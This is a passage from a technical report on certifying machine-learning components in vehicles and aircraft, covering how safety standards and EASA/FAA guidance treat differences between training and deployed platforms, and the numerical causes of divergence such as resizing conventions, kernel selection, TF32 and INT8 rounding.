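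The other text is a Global Technical Regulation. A UN official told Xinhua that the United States had endorsed it (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026), but it will not bind American carmakers unless NHTSA writes it into US rules.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the global regulation, lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and a mix of virtual, track and road tests. The track and road tests run on the car's own computer, so they include any effect of the platform, but they cover few situations compared with simulation. Because the proposal demands credible tests and a convincing safety case in general terms, a maker who relies on simulation should expect the authority to ask whether the simulated detector behaves like the one in the car.

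### A pedestrian detector moves into a car

Suppose a team tests its detector on a workstation, using 10,000 images that each show one pedestrian. The detector must find at least 98.5% of the pedestrians, and it finds 9,900, or 99.0%. The team then compiles the network for the vehicle's computer, keeping the weights at 32 bits. There the detector finds 9,895 pedestrians, or 98.95%, and passes again.

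In an image-by-image comparison, the compiled detector misses 12 pedestrians that the workstation version found and finds 7 new ones, a disagreement rate of 19 in 10,000, or 0.19%. Of the 12 missed pedestrians, 11 had workstation scores within 0.01 of the cut-off. The twelfth's score fell from 0.91 to 0.12. Rounding is very unlikely to cause a drop that large, so the team should look for a conversion error, such as a different method of resizing the image. If it finds one, that miss falls under ISO 26262, while the other 11 probably fall under ISO 21448.

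Whether the 11 misses matter depends on how long each one lasts. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 0.46 metres between frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the car travels only about half a metre in between, but if the score stays just below the cut-off for a full second, the car travels almost 14 metres. The team needs video sequences to measure this, because single images cannot show how long a miss lasts.

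| Text | Evidence it would call for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | An ASIL for the hazard, an analysis of workstation and vehicle differences, extra tests on the vehicle's computer and a confidence level for the compiler | Required of software in general |
| ISO 26262 | The image-by-image comparison, with an explanation of the twelfth miss | Recommended for design models and code, extended here to networks |
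| ISO 21448 | What the other 11 scenes have in common, how the misses affect braking and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Required for performance weaknesses, with the link to the platform inferred |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the detector, test results, grounds for trusting the framework and an assurance argument | Part of its framework, with testing on the vehicle's computer inferred |
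| TR 5469 | An analysis of any performance lost in optimisation and a check of simulation against real tests | Guidance, with requirements to follow in TS 22440 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that explains why the workstation results hold in the car | Safety case required, explanation inferred |
| UN rules | A safety case, a safety management system and virtual, track and road tests | Law where and when the rules take effect |
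| US federal law | No approval file for the detector before sale | Self-certification |

Running the 10,000 images once on the vehicle's computer can supply much of the test evidence in the table, provided the team saves each image's score as well as the total.

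## What aviation authorities ask

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks developers to set a tolerance for the difference between a trained network's outputs and those of the version that runs on the aircraft. None of the main medical or road vehicle texts includes this objective. EASA's guidance is not binding, and the developer chooses the size of the tolerance, but an assessor can cite a specific objective instead of interpreting a general one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent guidance and settles such questions project by project.

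### Why aviation addresses replication directly

Under the DO-178C standard (ED-12C in Europe), developers of conventional flight software trace requirements to the code that implements them. For more critical software, they also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither practice works well for a neural network. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to individual weights, and a single test can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

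The applicant, the company seeking approval, therefore relies heavily on tests of the trained model. Those tests usually run on a powerful computer that is not part of the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the differences between that computer and the aircraft's among the main obstacles to certification, which probably explains why aviation guidance covers moving the model from one to the other in such detail.

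The amount of evidence an applicant needs depends on the development assurance level (DAL). The scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept machine learning only at level C and below.

### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design and code, then up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W for machine learning, made of two Vs side by side. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

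In the learning V, the team produces the trained model. It builds datasets from the requirements, chooses metrics and candidate designs, trains the candidates and picks the best. It then evaluates that model on a test set not used in training. All of this normally happens on the reference platform.

In the implementation V, the team turns the trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, which EASA calls the inference model. The team converts, optimises and compiles the network, then checks its speed, memory use and accuracy, and connects it to the sensors. Conventional system engineering and safety assessment continue around both Vs, as a diagram in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows.

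EASA has the applicant use the same test set at the end of each V. A team building a network that detects runways would therefore already have the images it needs to compare the trained and inference models image by image. EASA warns that the test set may lose its independence if the team changes the data or the training after a poor result. A team that keeps adjusting its compiler settings until the inference model passes the test runs a similar risk, although EASA does not discuss that case.

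### The machine learning model description

Once the team has verified the trained model, EASA asks it to write a description of that model, which links the two Vs. The team must validate this description before implementation starts. Valot and colleagues call it the machine learning model description (MLMD) and distinguish it from the trained model, a set of files whose behaviour depends partly on the framework that loads them. The MLMD should specify unambiguously what the model computes, so that a programmer who has never seen the training code can implement it.

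It is hard to describe a network unambiguously. For example, "resize the image to 224 by 224 pixels" does not specify how to calculate the new pixels, so two careful programmers could feed different images to the same network. "Round to the nearest integer" does not specify whether 2.5 becomes 2 or 3. An ONNX file is an obvious starting point for the description, but it inherits the gaps in ONNX's operator definitions. Restricted operator profiles and code generators can remove some of these gaps.

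The implementation must then preserve the description's meaning, or semantics. If the description defines each operation on ideal real numbers, every computer will depart from it slightly, so the applicant needs a tolerance. If it also fixes the number format, the order of every addition and the method for functions such as exponentials, a programmer can reproduce it bit for bit, but may have to give up the fastest kernels. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, have developed a method for showing that an implementation replicates its description at a chosen level of strictness.

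### EASA's objectives for implementation

EASA's detailed expectations are in its Concept Paper on machine learning. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the paper as an early view of what it may expect, rather than definitive guidance, but it can apply the objectives to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. These objectives matter most for replication:

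| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess the system's safety, including the performance metrics that later tests report |
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation "that may affect the model behaviour", such as quantisation, and assess its impact |
| LM-15 | Describe the final trained model |
| IMP-01 | Write the implementation requirements, including tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's |
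| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation after training, along with the tools and hardware it needs, and validate its effect |
| IMP-05 | Develop the onboard software and hardware under suitable assurance processes |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has "adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| IMP-07 | Identify how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model, and assess the possible effects |
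| IMP-08 | Measure the inference model's performance on the test set and explain any divergence from the trained model's metrics |

The tolerance in IMP-01 also helps to decide which V an optimisation belongs in. EASA allows an optimisation during implementation only if it does not affect the model's behaviour or performance. Its examples include fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications. Both usually change the last digits of a result, but EASA asks the applicant to confirm that there is no impact "taking into account the expected tolerances", so changes within those tolerances are acceptable.

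Suppose the runway detector has a tolerance of 0.001 on its scores. If Winograd convolution changes them by at most 0.0004, it can stay in the implementation V. If 8-bit quantisation changes some scores by 0.03, it belongs in the learning V under LM-06. The team then verifies the quantised model as its trained model, and the tolerance applies to the difference between that model's scores in the laboratory and on the aircraft. This separates the effect of quantisation from that of the platform.

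IMP-06 allows outputs to change as long as the listed properties still hold, so which changes are acceptable depends on what the applicant lists. Changed answers that cancel out, as in Shin's study, would pass if the only property is 98% accuracy, but would fail if the list also includes "same decision on every test image". EASA expects applicants to need special methods for this objective, such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling.

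The platform analysis in IMP-07 covers differences such as the mathematical libraries and the machine learning framework. An applicant can skip it by verifying all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. EASA thus explicitly lets applicants choose between repeating the tests and arguing for replication. Running the test set on the aircraft's computer is probably not enough to skip the analysis, because the model's properties can also include stability under sensor noise and robustness in adverse conditions. The applicant is expected to check both on the inference model under separate objectives, IMP-09 and IMP-10. Those checks could expose the kind of weakness that Wang and colleagues found in multi-GPU deployments.

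Read literally, IMP-07 covers differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, which need not be the one on the aircraft. A team that trained its model and verified the inference model on the same workstation would find no difference to analyse, even if the aircraft used a different platform. IMP-11 closes much of this gap by requiring at least some requirements-based tests on the target platform.

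EASA expects existing aviation guidance to cover ordinary processors and programmable chips, but says that graphics processors (GPUs) will need their own guidance. Its reasons include non-deterministic pipelining, in which the hardware does not always schedule work in the same way, and interference between tasks that share the chip. An applicant who puts a GPU on board therefore has more to agree with EASA in advance than one who uses a conventional processor.

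### Changing the computer after approval

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise EASA's position on a changed inference platform in two points: the applicant needs an impact analysis to find out which objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The Concept Paper contains a table that does much of this analysis. It lists which objectives apply again after four kinds of change, two of which involve the platform or the tools:

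| | New inference platform | New development environment, such as a newer framework version |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Reuse earlier evidence | Reuse earlier evidence |
| Learning objectives LM-01 to LM-15 | Reuse earlier evidence | Apply again |
| Implementation objectives IMP-01 to IMP-11 | Apply again | Apply again |
| Final checks that verification is complete | Apply again | Apply again |

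If a manufacturer replaces the processor behind the runway detector, it can therefore keep the trained model and the evidence from the learning V without collecting new images or retraining the network. It must go through the implementation V again, which means reviewing the tolerance, repeating the comparison and rerunning the tests on the new processor.

EASA's description of a new inference platform includes changes to the hardware or software architecture, but does not specify whether a new compiler version or driver counts. Either can change the order of additions, so the cautious approach is to treat both as platform changes and use the impact analysis to determine whether a short comparison is enough.

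An applicant who buys a finished model must still do this work. EASA distinguishes commercial models that the applicant must convert from those supplied as a library already verified on some platform. For the library, the applicant can skip the objectives on conversion and development, but IMP-06 to IMP-11 still apply. A supplier's test report from a different processor would be useful evidence, but would not satisfy those objectives by itself.

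### Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on June 3, 2026 and accepted comments until August 12. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the main changes widen the paper's scope to include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention changes to the implementation objectives, so applicants who have planned around Issue 02 should compare the wording of the two issues.

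The draft keeps the W-shaped process, according to mefby's personal blog *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The blog also reports a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step, within limits, for a system that is shown to make operations safer overall. That could reduce the evidence needed for an implementation without making it any more faithful to the trained model. As of December 5, 2026, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still lists Issue 03 as "Proposed".

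The other text, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, could have more legal weight. EASA publishes an NPA as a draft for comment before it changes its rules or specifications. It issued this one in November 2025 to set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules, much as they apply to cars through vehicle rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the NPA's subjects.

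NPA 2025-07 provides a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list the second NPA among its recent work. For now, an applicant has to agree with EASA on the evidence for replication as part of its own project.

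### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards for detailed methods. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has been working on a standard for machine learning since 2019. The draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and it covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised models (those that learn from examples with known answers) that do not keep learning in service, at assurance level C at most.

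The standard would treat the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, the machine learning constituent. This is useful for replication because the unit includes steps such as image resizing. A comparison that starts after resizing would miss any difference in how the image was resized.

A constituent may consist of several hardware and software items, such as a chip that prepares the image and a processor that runs the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to verify the constituent's fidelity to the trained model after integration, not item by item. Two items can each meet their own tolerance and still produce a final score outside the constituent's tolerance.

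The slides also say that the draft treats graphics processors and other supporting hardware as "random hardware". Presumably, engineers would use failure rates to account for chance failures, such as a faulty memory cell. Failure rates would not cover a rounding difference, because it can occur in the same way on every unit of the same design. The applicant would have to deal with it when checking the implementation.

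The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, last archived on October 27, 2026, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. It gave June 2027 as the target for two companion reports, one with supporting information and one on use cases. Applicants may therefore have the standard several months before its official examples.

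EASA is concerned that the standard may come too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process rather than on evaluating the deployed system.

### The FAA and Collins Aerospace's cruise level adviser

The FAA's objection reflects its general approach, which is to have each applicant write requirements for characteristics such as the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. Evidence from the deployed system already includes the effect of the target platform, so a limit on how far its outputs may differ from the trained model's matters less. The applicant must still argue that the deployed model replicates the trained one for any evidence that comes only from the training environment.

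The FAA uses issue papers to agree on how an applicant will demonstrate compliance. Each paper records the solution to a new certification question in a particular project. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, went through this process with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D, where a failure has only minor effects.

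Collins began with a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only one component of the software.

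Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, do not describe how the company checked the implemented network against the trained one. The lack of regulatory relief suggests that the ordinary software rules applied. Even at level D, DO-178C calls for testing the executable program against its high-level requirements and showing that it is compatible with the target computer. Those checks would catch a badly converted network, but they do not require comparing its outputs with the trained model's.

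Unlike a runway detector, the Collins network approximates an existing algorithm, so engineers can calculate a reference answer for any flight condition. They can then compare the implemented network's output directly with the algorithm's, without labelled images or using the trained network as an intermediate step.

The consequences of a platform difference would also be small. If the network estimated the best altitude and the software rounded it to the nearest 1,000 feet, estimates of 35,499 feet on one computer and 35,501 on another would produce recommendations of 35,000 and 36,000 feet. The pilot can reject either one, and following the worse one would probably burn only a little extra fuel. An applicant at level C, where a failure could substantially increase the crew's workload or reduce safety margins, would need a stronger argument than this one.

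## Where floating-point results diverge between platforms

When two platforms give different outputs for the same scan, the cause may lie anywhere between the stored image file and the final decision, so an engineer who analyses platform differences for EASA or under ISO 26262 has to check each step. The size of the difference depends on the cause. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic usually changes a score only around its sixth or seventh digit, while a faulty model conversion can change the label on every image.

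### Decoding and resizing

Differences can arise before the network runs. A JPEG file stores an image as a set of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Decoders round differently and use different methods to enlarge the colour information, which most JPEG files store at a lower resolution. Two correct decoders may therefore produce pixel values that differ by a level or two out of 255. One level is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale that many networks use, tens of thousands of times larger than a 32-bit rounding error.

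Lossless formats, which hospitals use for many scans, avoid this problem because every correct decoder recovers the same pixels. But software must still map the scan's thousands of brightness levels to the network's input range, and two programs may cut off the brightest and darkest values at different points.

Resizing can change pixels much more. Suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels with values 10, 20, 60 and 200 to two pixels by linear interpolation. The result depends on how it lines up the old and new pixels:

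- If it lines up the pixels' outer edges, it samples halfway between the first and second pixels and halfway between the third and fourth. The result is 15 and 130.
- If it lines up the centres of the end pixels, it keeps the first and last values, 10 and 200.
- If it simply takes every second position, it keeps the first and third values, 10 and 60.

ONNX's resize operator offers all three conventions, so a developer who rewrites this step for a vehicle computer can easily pick the wrong one.

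### Conversion between frameworks

A converter copies the weights and translates each operation into its equivalent in the new framework. Copying requires no arithmetic, so the weights should be bit-identical to the originals.

*DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of converting three well-known image classifiers between four frameworks: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for small devices. Of 36 attempted conversions, 11 crashed, 15 produced a model that labelled some of the 5,500 test images differently, and 10 changed no labels. In 11 of the 15, more than 35% of the labels changed. In the worst case, converting ResNet101 from TFLite to Keras changed all of them.

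Rounding is very unlikely to explain changes on this scale, because 5,500 ordinary images will not all be near-ties. The group also ran the unconverted models on four GPUs, from a mobile chip to a server card, and at three levels of compiler optimisation. No labels changed, even at the level that lets the compiler break the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic.

Louloudakis and colleagues traced one milder case in detail. Converting the classifier InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite changed 4% of the labels, for example from scooter to moped and from wallaby to Italian greyhound. The converted weights differed from the originals by 0.0003 on average and by up to 0.011. Restoring the original weights removed the disagreement. The group suggests that rounding may have altered the weights, but ordinary 32-bit rounding would change a weight of 1 by at most 0.00000006, so a fault in the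 converter fits better. Applying that diagnosis to the 100% case is an inference from the size of the change, because the detailed analysis covered only the InceptionV3 conversion.

The maximum is also unstable. An earlier version of the preprint gave it as 72%, while the March 2024 version gives 100%. A maximum depends only on the worst conversion, so adding or rerunning one case can change it that much. Neither figure is an estimate of how often changing the processor alters a label.

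### Merged operations

A compiler usually simplifies a model before it runs. One common rewrite combines a convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales the convolution's results by fixed numbers. The compiler multiplies the weights by the scale in advance, so the processor carries out one operation instead of two. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists algebraic rewrites among the causes of differing results on GPUs.

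The machine that keeps three significant digits shows why. Take an input of 4.56, a weight of 1.23 and a scale of 0.789.

- As two operations, 4.56 × 1.23 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61. Then 5.61 × 0.789 = 4.42629, which rounds to 4.43.
- As one merged operation, the compiler first computes 1.23 × 0.789 = 0.97047, which rounds to 0.970. Then 4.56 × 0.970 = 4.4232, which rounds to 4.42.

The exact answer is about 4.4253, so both results are about equally accurate. Merging can also remove a rounding step. A 16-bit network rounds each intermediate result to 16 bits before writing it to memory, while a merged kernel can keep it at 32 bits until the end.

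### Choice of convolution algorithm

A processor can compute a convolution directly from the definition, as a large matrix multiplication, through a Fourier transform or with Winograd's method. These methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

Winograd's method shows this most clearly. Suppose a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ slides over four pixels, d₀ to d₃, and produces two numbers:

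y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂
y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

Computed directly, this takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four, if the software prepares the sums of weights in advance:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀
m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃
y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄

To compute y₀, Winograd's method subtracts the product d₂g₀, which is not a term of y₀, in m₁ and adds it back through m₂ and m₃. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding can leave a small residue that the direct method never produces.

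The fastest algorithm depends on the image size, the filter and the GPU, so cuDNN's automatic tuning may pick a different one on each platform. *Mojo* (2026) warns that upgrading cuDNN may also silently change the default kernel for a given input size, even if the developer's code stays the same.

### Why two TensorRT builds can differ

TensorRT, NVIDIA's optimiser, makes most of these choices once, in a build phase. According to NVIDIA's guide for vehicle computers, TensorRT times the available kernels for each layer on the target GPU and keeps the fastest. It then saves the selected kernels and the weights in a file called an engine, which the application loads and runs.

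The timings are noisy because the GPU's clock speed fluctuates and other programs may be using the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, TensorRT by default averages at least four runs of each kernel. Suppose kernel A takes 50.1 microseconds and kernel B takes 50.3. If a brief slowdown adds half a microsecond to A's average during the second build, TensorRT picks B instead. The two kernels may add numbers in a different order, so the two engines can give slightly different scores even with the same model, GPU and software versions. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that separate builds will typically not give bit-identical results.

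A finished engine is deterministic in a fixed environment, except for layers that generate random numbers and some operations that write several values to the same position. Tests should use the engine file itself, since rebuilding from the same ONNX file may produce a different engine.

By default, NVIDIA guarantees that a TensorRT engine works correctly only with the operating system, processor architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. The workstation's engine therefore usually can't be copied to the car, and a team that uses TensorRT on both machines will normally have two separately built engines to compare.

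In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues checked whether this matters for driver assistance. They built three engines of each network with TensorRT and with two open-source compilers, using 16-bit arithmetic on small NVIDIA computers. With all three compilers, engines built from the same model could give different results for the same image. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this for TensorRT, since ResNet-50 scored 78.82% before optimisation and 78.86% after. In an earlier study, *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues had found such disagreements between two devices and between engines built on the same device.

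In TensorRT 10, competing kernels could run at different precisions, according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. Version 11.0 removed this cause of divergence by requiring the model to specify the precision of every value, but TensorRT still chooses kernels by timing. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) switched off quantisation and every automatic reduction in precision, and TensorRT still merged operations and selected algorithms. Developers can repeat an earlier build's choices by reusing its saved timings.

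### Parallel sums and fused multiply-add

When groups of threads on a GPU share a long sum, the result is the same on every run if the GPU stores the partial sums and adds them in a fixed order. With atomic addition, each group adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which group finishes first. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that memory delays, clock speed and heat make this order effectively random. The study also found that separate cards of the same model gave identical outputs. A hospital should therefore be able to replace a broken card with another of the same model without changing any scores, provided that the software stays the same and gives the same results on every run.

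Batch size, the number of images a GPU processes together, can also affect the sum. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, picks its kernel based on the dimensions of the problem, so the arithmetic changes with the batch size. NVIDIA adds that an image's output may change if the image moves to another position in the batch or has different neighbours. A developer who tests 32 scans at a time and a hospital that processes them one by one could get different scores on identical computers.

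Fused multiply-add rounds once instead of twice, which matters most when subtracting nearly equal numbers. On the three-digit machine, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with a fused instruction, because the product, 5.6088, is not rounded before the subtraction. With separate instructions, the product first rounds to 5.61 and the answer is 0.01, about 14% higher. *EigenAI* (2026) reports subtle differences in fused operations and rounding between NVIDIA's A100 and H100, two generations of server GPU.

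### Reduced precision by default

Some GPUs use a coarser number format unless the developer switches it off. NVIDIA cards released since 2020 support TF32, which rounds the inputs of each multiplication to 11 significant binary digits, or about three decimal digits, and adds the products in 32-bit precision. In this format, 1.0004 becomes 1. Rounding can change each input by up to about 0.05%, roughly 8,000 times the limit for ordinary 32-bit rounding.

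PyTorch allows TF32 by default for convolutions, even though the program still labels the numbers as 32-bit. A model tested on a 2018 GPU may therefore switch to TF32 when a hospital installs it on a 2022 GPU, with no change to the code or the model file. Similarly, a model in TensorRT 11 specifies a precision for every value, but a separate setting controls whether the GPU may use TF32 for values marked as 32-bit.

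The effect of TF32 is easy to mistake for a hardware fault or unusually bad rounding. Repeating the comparison with TF32 switched off on the newer card shows how much of the difference it caused. Eight-bit models diverge in other ways, which need separate tests.

### Sorting and ties

After the network has finished, a tiny difference can still change how the software orders its results, as with the overlapping boxes in Li's example.

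Two platforms can compute identical scores for a detector's boxes and still keep different boxes when scores tie, because some sorting routines keep tied items in their original order while others may return them in any order. Ties are common at low precision because a 16-bit floating-point number can take only 1,024 different values from 0.5 up to 1. If the scores spread evenly over that range, about 40 boxes give an even chance that at least two tie.

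### Seventy-five platforms and 26 outputs

Schlögl and colleagues measured many of these effects together in 2023. They ran three image classifiers, with three images each, on 64 CPU-based and 11 GPU-based platforms. They used TensorFlow 2.5.0, which dates from 2021, so their results are a historical baseline rather than an estimate for current hardware.

The group put two platforms in the same class if their final confidence scores were identical in every digit. For a given model and image, there were up to 26 classes, with at most 16 among the CPUs and ten among the GPUs. A single class would have meant that the platform made no difference. For the largest model, each type of GPU produced a different output.

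The CPU classes followed the processors' vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight 32-bit numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles 16, so the partial sums differ. On two-core machines, the classifier ResNet-18 gave five different outputs, one on AMD processors and four on successive groups of Intel generations. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of vector width and fused multiply-add, because the features that mark 256-bit and fused instructions always appear together in the processor list that Schlögl and colleagues published.

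The number of classes also depended on the number of cores. It fell from five to three as the cores increased from two to 16, probably because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. Intel's Skylake processors gave a different ResNet-18 output at each of two, four, eight and 16 cores. A hospital could therefore change a score by assigning more cores to a virtual machine, even if the processor stayed the same.

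On GPUs, the main cause of divergence was the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow timed each candidate only once, on random data, just before the first inference. Two NVIDIA cards, the GTX 1650 and the RTX 2070, produced identical results until the last three convolutions, where the GTX 1650 used Winograd's method and the RTX 2070 used matrix multiplication. A third card, the P100, ran the same model on the same image 33 times, using six sequences of algorithms and producing four different outputs. Of the 99 GPU results, 39 varied between runs, while every CPU result repeated.

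Once the group controlled for the causes it had found, the GPU results repeated too, which rules out randomly ordered additions in that experiment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* did find such additions in particular kernels for quantised language models. Whether a GPU program has this problem therefore depends on the kernels it uses.

The first convolution already split the platforms into several classes, but the differences did not grow steadily from layer to layer. Layers that set negative numbers to zero often reduced them, and one later convolution merged two classes. On a selection of CPUs, ResNet-18's results fell into nine classes at 32 bits, four at 64 bits and, unexpectedly, only three at 16 bits. Coarse rounding hides many small differences, but those that remain are larger, because the last digit of a 16-bit number is worth about 8,000 times as much as that of a 32-bit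 number.

Three images per model are far too few to measure how often labels change, although Schlögl and colleagues say that labels rarely change with natural images. The image whose label they saw change from "Shirt" to "Coat", at a score near 0.5, came from their earlier search, not from these tests.

### Five accelerator families in 2025

In November 2025, Wen, Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to newer hardware in *Mind the Gap*. They cut about 4,000 real models into pieces, joined the pieces at random into 100,000 new models and fed them random inputs. Of these new models, 87,840 ran on all five platforms. They used NVIDIA's H200 as the baseline and counted a model as inconsistent if any output number differed from the baseline by more than a set tolerance.

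| Platform | Models with inconsistent outputs |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple Mac M4 Pro | 14.1% |

The tolerance was 0.0005 plus 0.0001 times the size of the number. For a score of 2.31, that is about 0.0007, so most 32-bit rounding differences counted as agreement. Many of the larger differences had causes other than rounding. *Mind the Gap* identifies 13 faulty operations on the Huawei platform and 11 on the Mac. On the Mac, for example, an operation that adds a border to an array overwrote existing data when the border was very large.

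The platforms also handled invalid results differently. AMD's and Intel's cards sometimes returned infinity where NVIDIA's returned "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. The Mac sometimes turned that marker into zero, which hides the error from later checks. AMD's card reported about 1,700 fewer attempts to read outside an array than NVIDIA's, because it often kept running and produced a plausible-looking output. Compiling the models for speed caused further disagreements in about 1.1% of them on the Mac and Huawei platforms.

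These percentages are not failure rates for finished products. The study used random combinations of operations and random inputs, which expose faults well, whereas a chest-scan classifier applies a small set of common operations to ordinary images. The study also counted models rather than decisions, so it does not show how many labels would change. It does show that a new brand of accelerator needs tests for faulty operations as well as for rounding.

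### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can narrow down the cause of a disagreement from its size and from which images it affects. The sizes below are rough guides for scores between 0 and 1, and an unusually sensitive network can exceed them.

| Cause | Typical size | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding at 32 bits, from a different kernel, order of addition or merged operation | 0.0000001 to 0.00001 in a score | Many scores differ slightly, but labels change only at near-ties. The difference may vary with the engine build or batch size. |
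| Changed precision, such as TF32 or 16-bit arithmetic | 0.0001 to 0.01 in a score | Scores differ more on most images, and most of the difference disappears when both platforms use full 32-bit arithmetic. |
| Conversion fault | No upper limit; 3% to 100% of labels in the affected *DeltaNN* conversions | Confident answers change, some classes suffer much more than others, or the model crashes. The fault usually follows the converted file from one processor to another. |
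| Different preprocessing | 0.004 per brightness level in the input, and far more at sharp edges after resizing | The network's inputs already differ. Small objects and fine detail suffer most, and the difference disappears when both platforms receive the same prepared image. |

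## Eight-bit models on vehicle hardware

Computers add whole numbers exactly in any order, which lets INT8 networks avoid most rounding differences between platforms on some hardware. Results can still differ because each layer must also convert its result back to 8 bits, and runtimes do this in different ways. In the September 2026 study by Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, most pairs of processors gave different answers for about 4% of the images, although the 32-bit version of the network had given the same answers on every processor.

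### One number through an INT8 layer

Much INT8 software follows a scheme that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, developed at Google. It represents each real number r by an integer q:

r = S(q − Z)

The scale S is the size of one integer step, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. Suppose a layer computes one output from three inputs, and every zero point is 0:

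1. **Quantise.** With an input scale of 0.05, the inputs 0.20, 0.10 and −0.10 become 4, 2 and −2. With a weight scale of 0.01, the weights 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01 become 3, 5 and 1.
2. **Multiply.** The products are 12, 10 and −2.
3. **Add.** The processor adds the products as 32-bit integers and gets 20, whatever the order.
4. **Rescale.** The output has its own scale, here 0.004, so the processor multiplies the sum by M = 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.004 = 0.125 and gets 2.5.
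5. **Round.** An 8-bit integer cannot hold 2.5. The rule in ONNX's *QuantizeLinear* rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 2. Jacob and colleagues round halves away from zero, which gives 3.

The exact answer is 0.010, but one platform passes 0.008 to the next layer and the other passes 0.012. Some ARM processors have a rounding instruction that follows another rule and always rounds halves upward, so −1.5 becomes −1 instead of −2. Jacob and colleagues warn that the resulting upward bias can significantly reduce a network's accuracy.

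M rarely produces an exact half. But software also rounds M, and two kernels may apply the scales in different orders, so one may round a value near a half up while the other rounds it down. The outputs then differ by one integer step, about 0.4% of the 8-bit range, which is far larger than a 32-bit rounding error. This is probably why INT8 models can change more labels than 32-bit models, even though their arithmetic has fewer places where results can differ.

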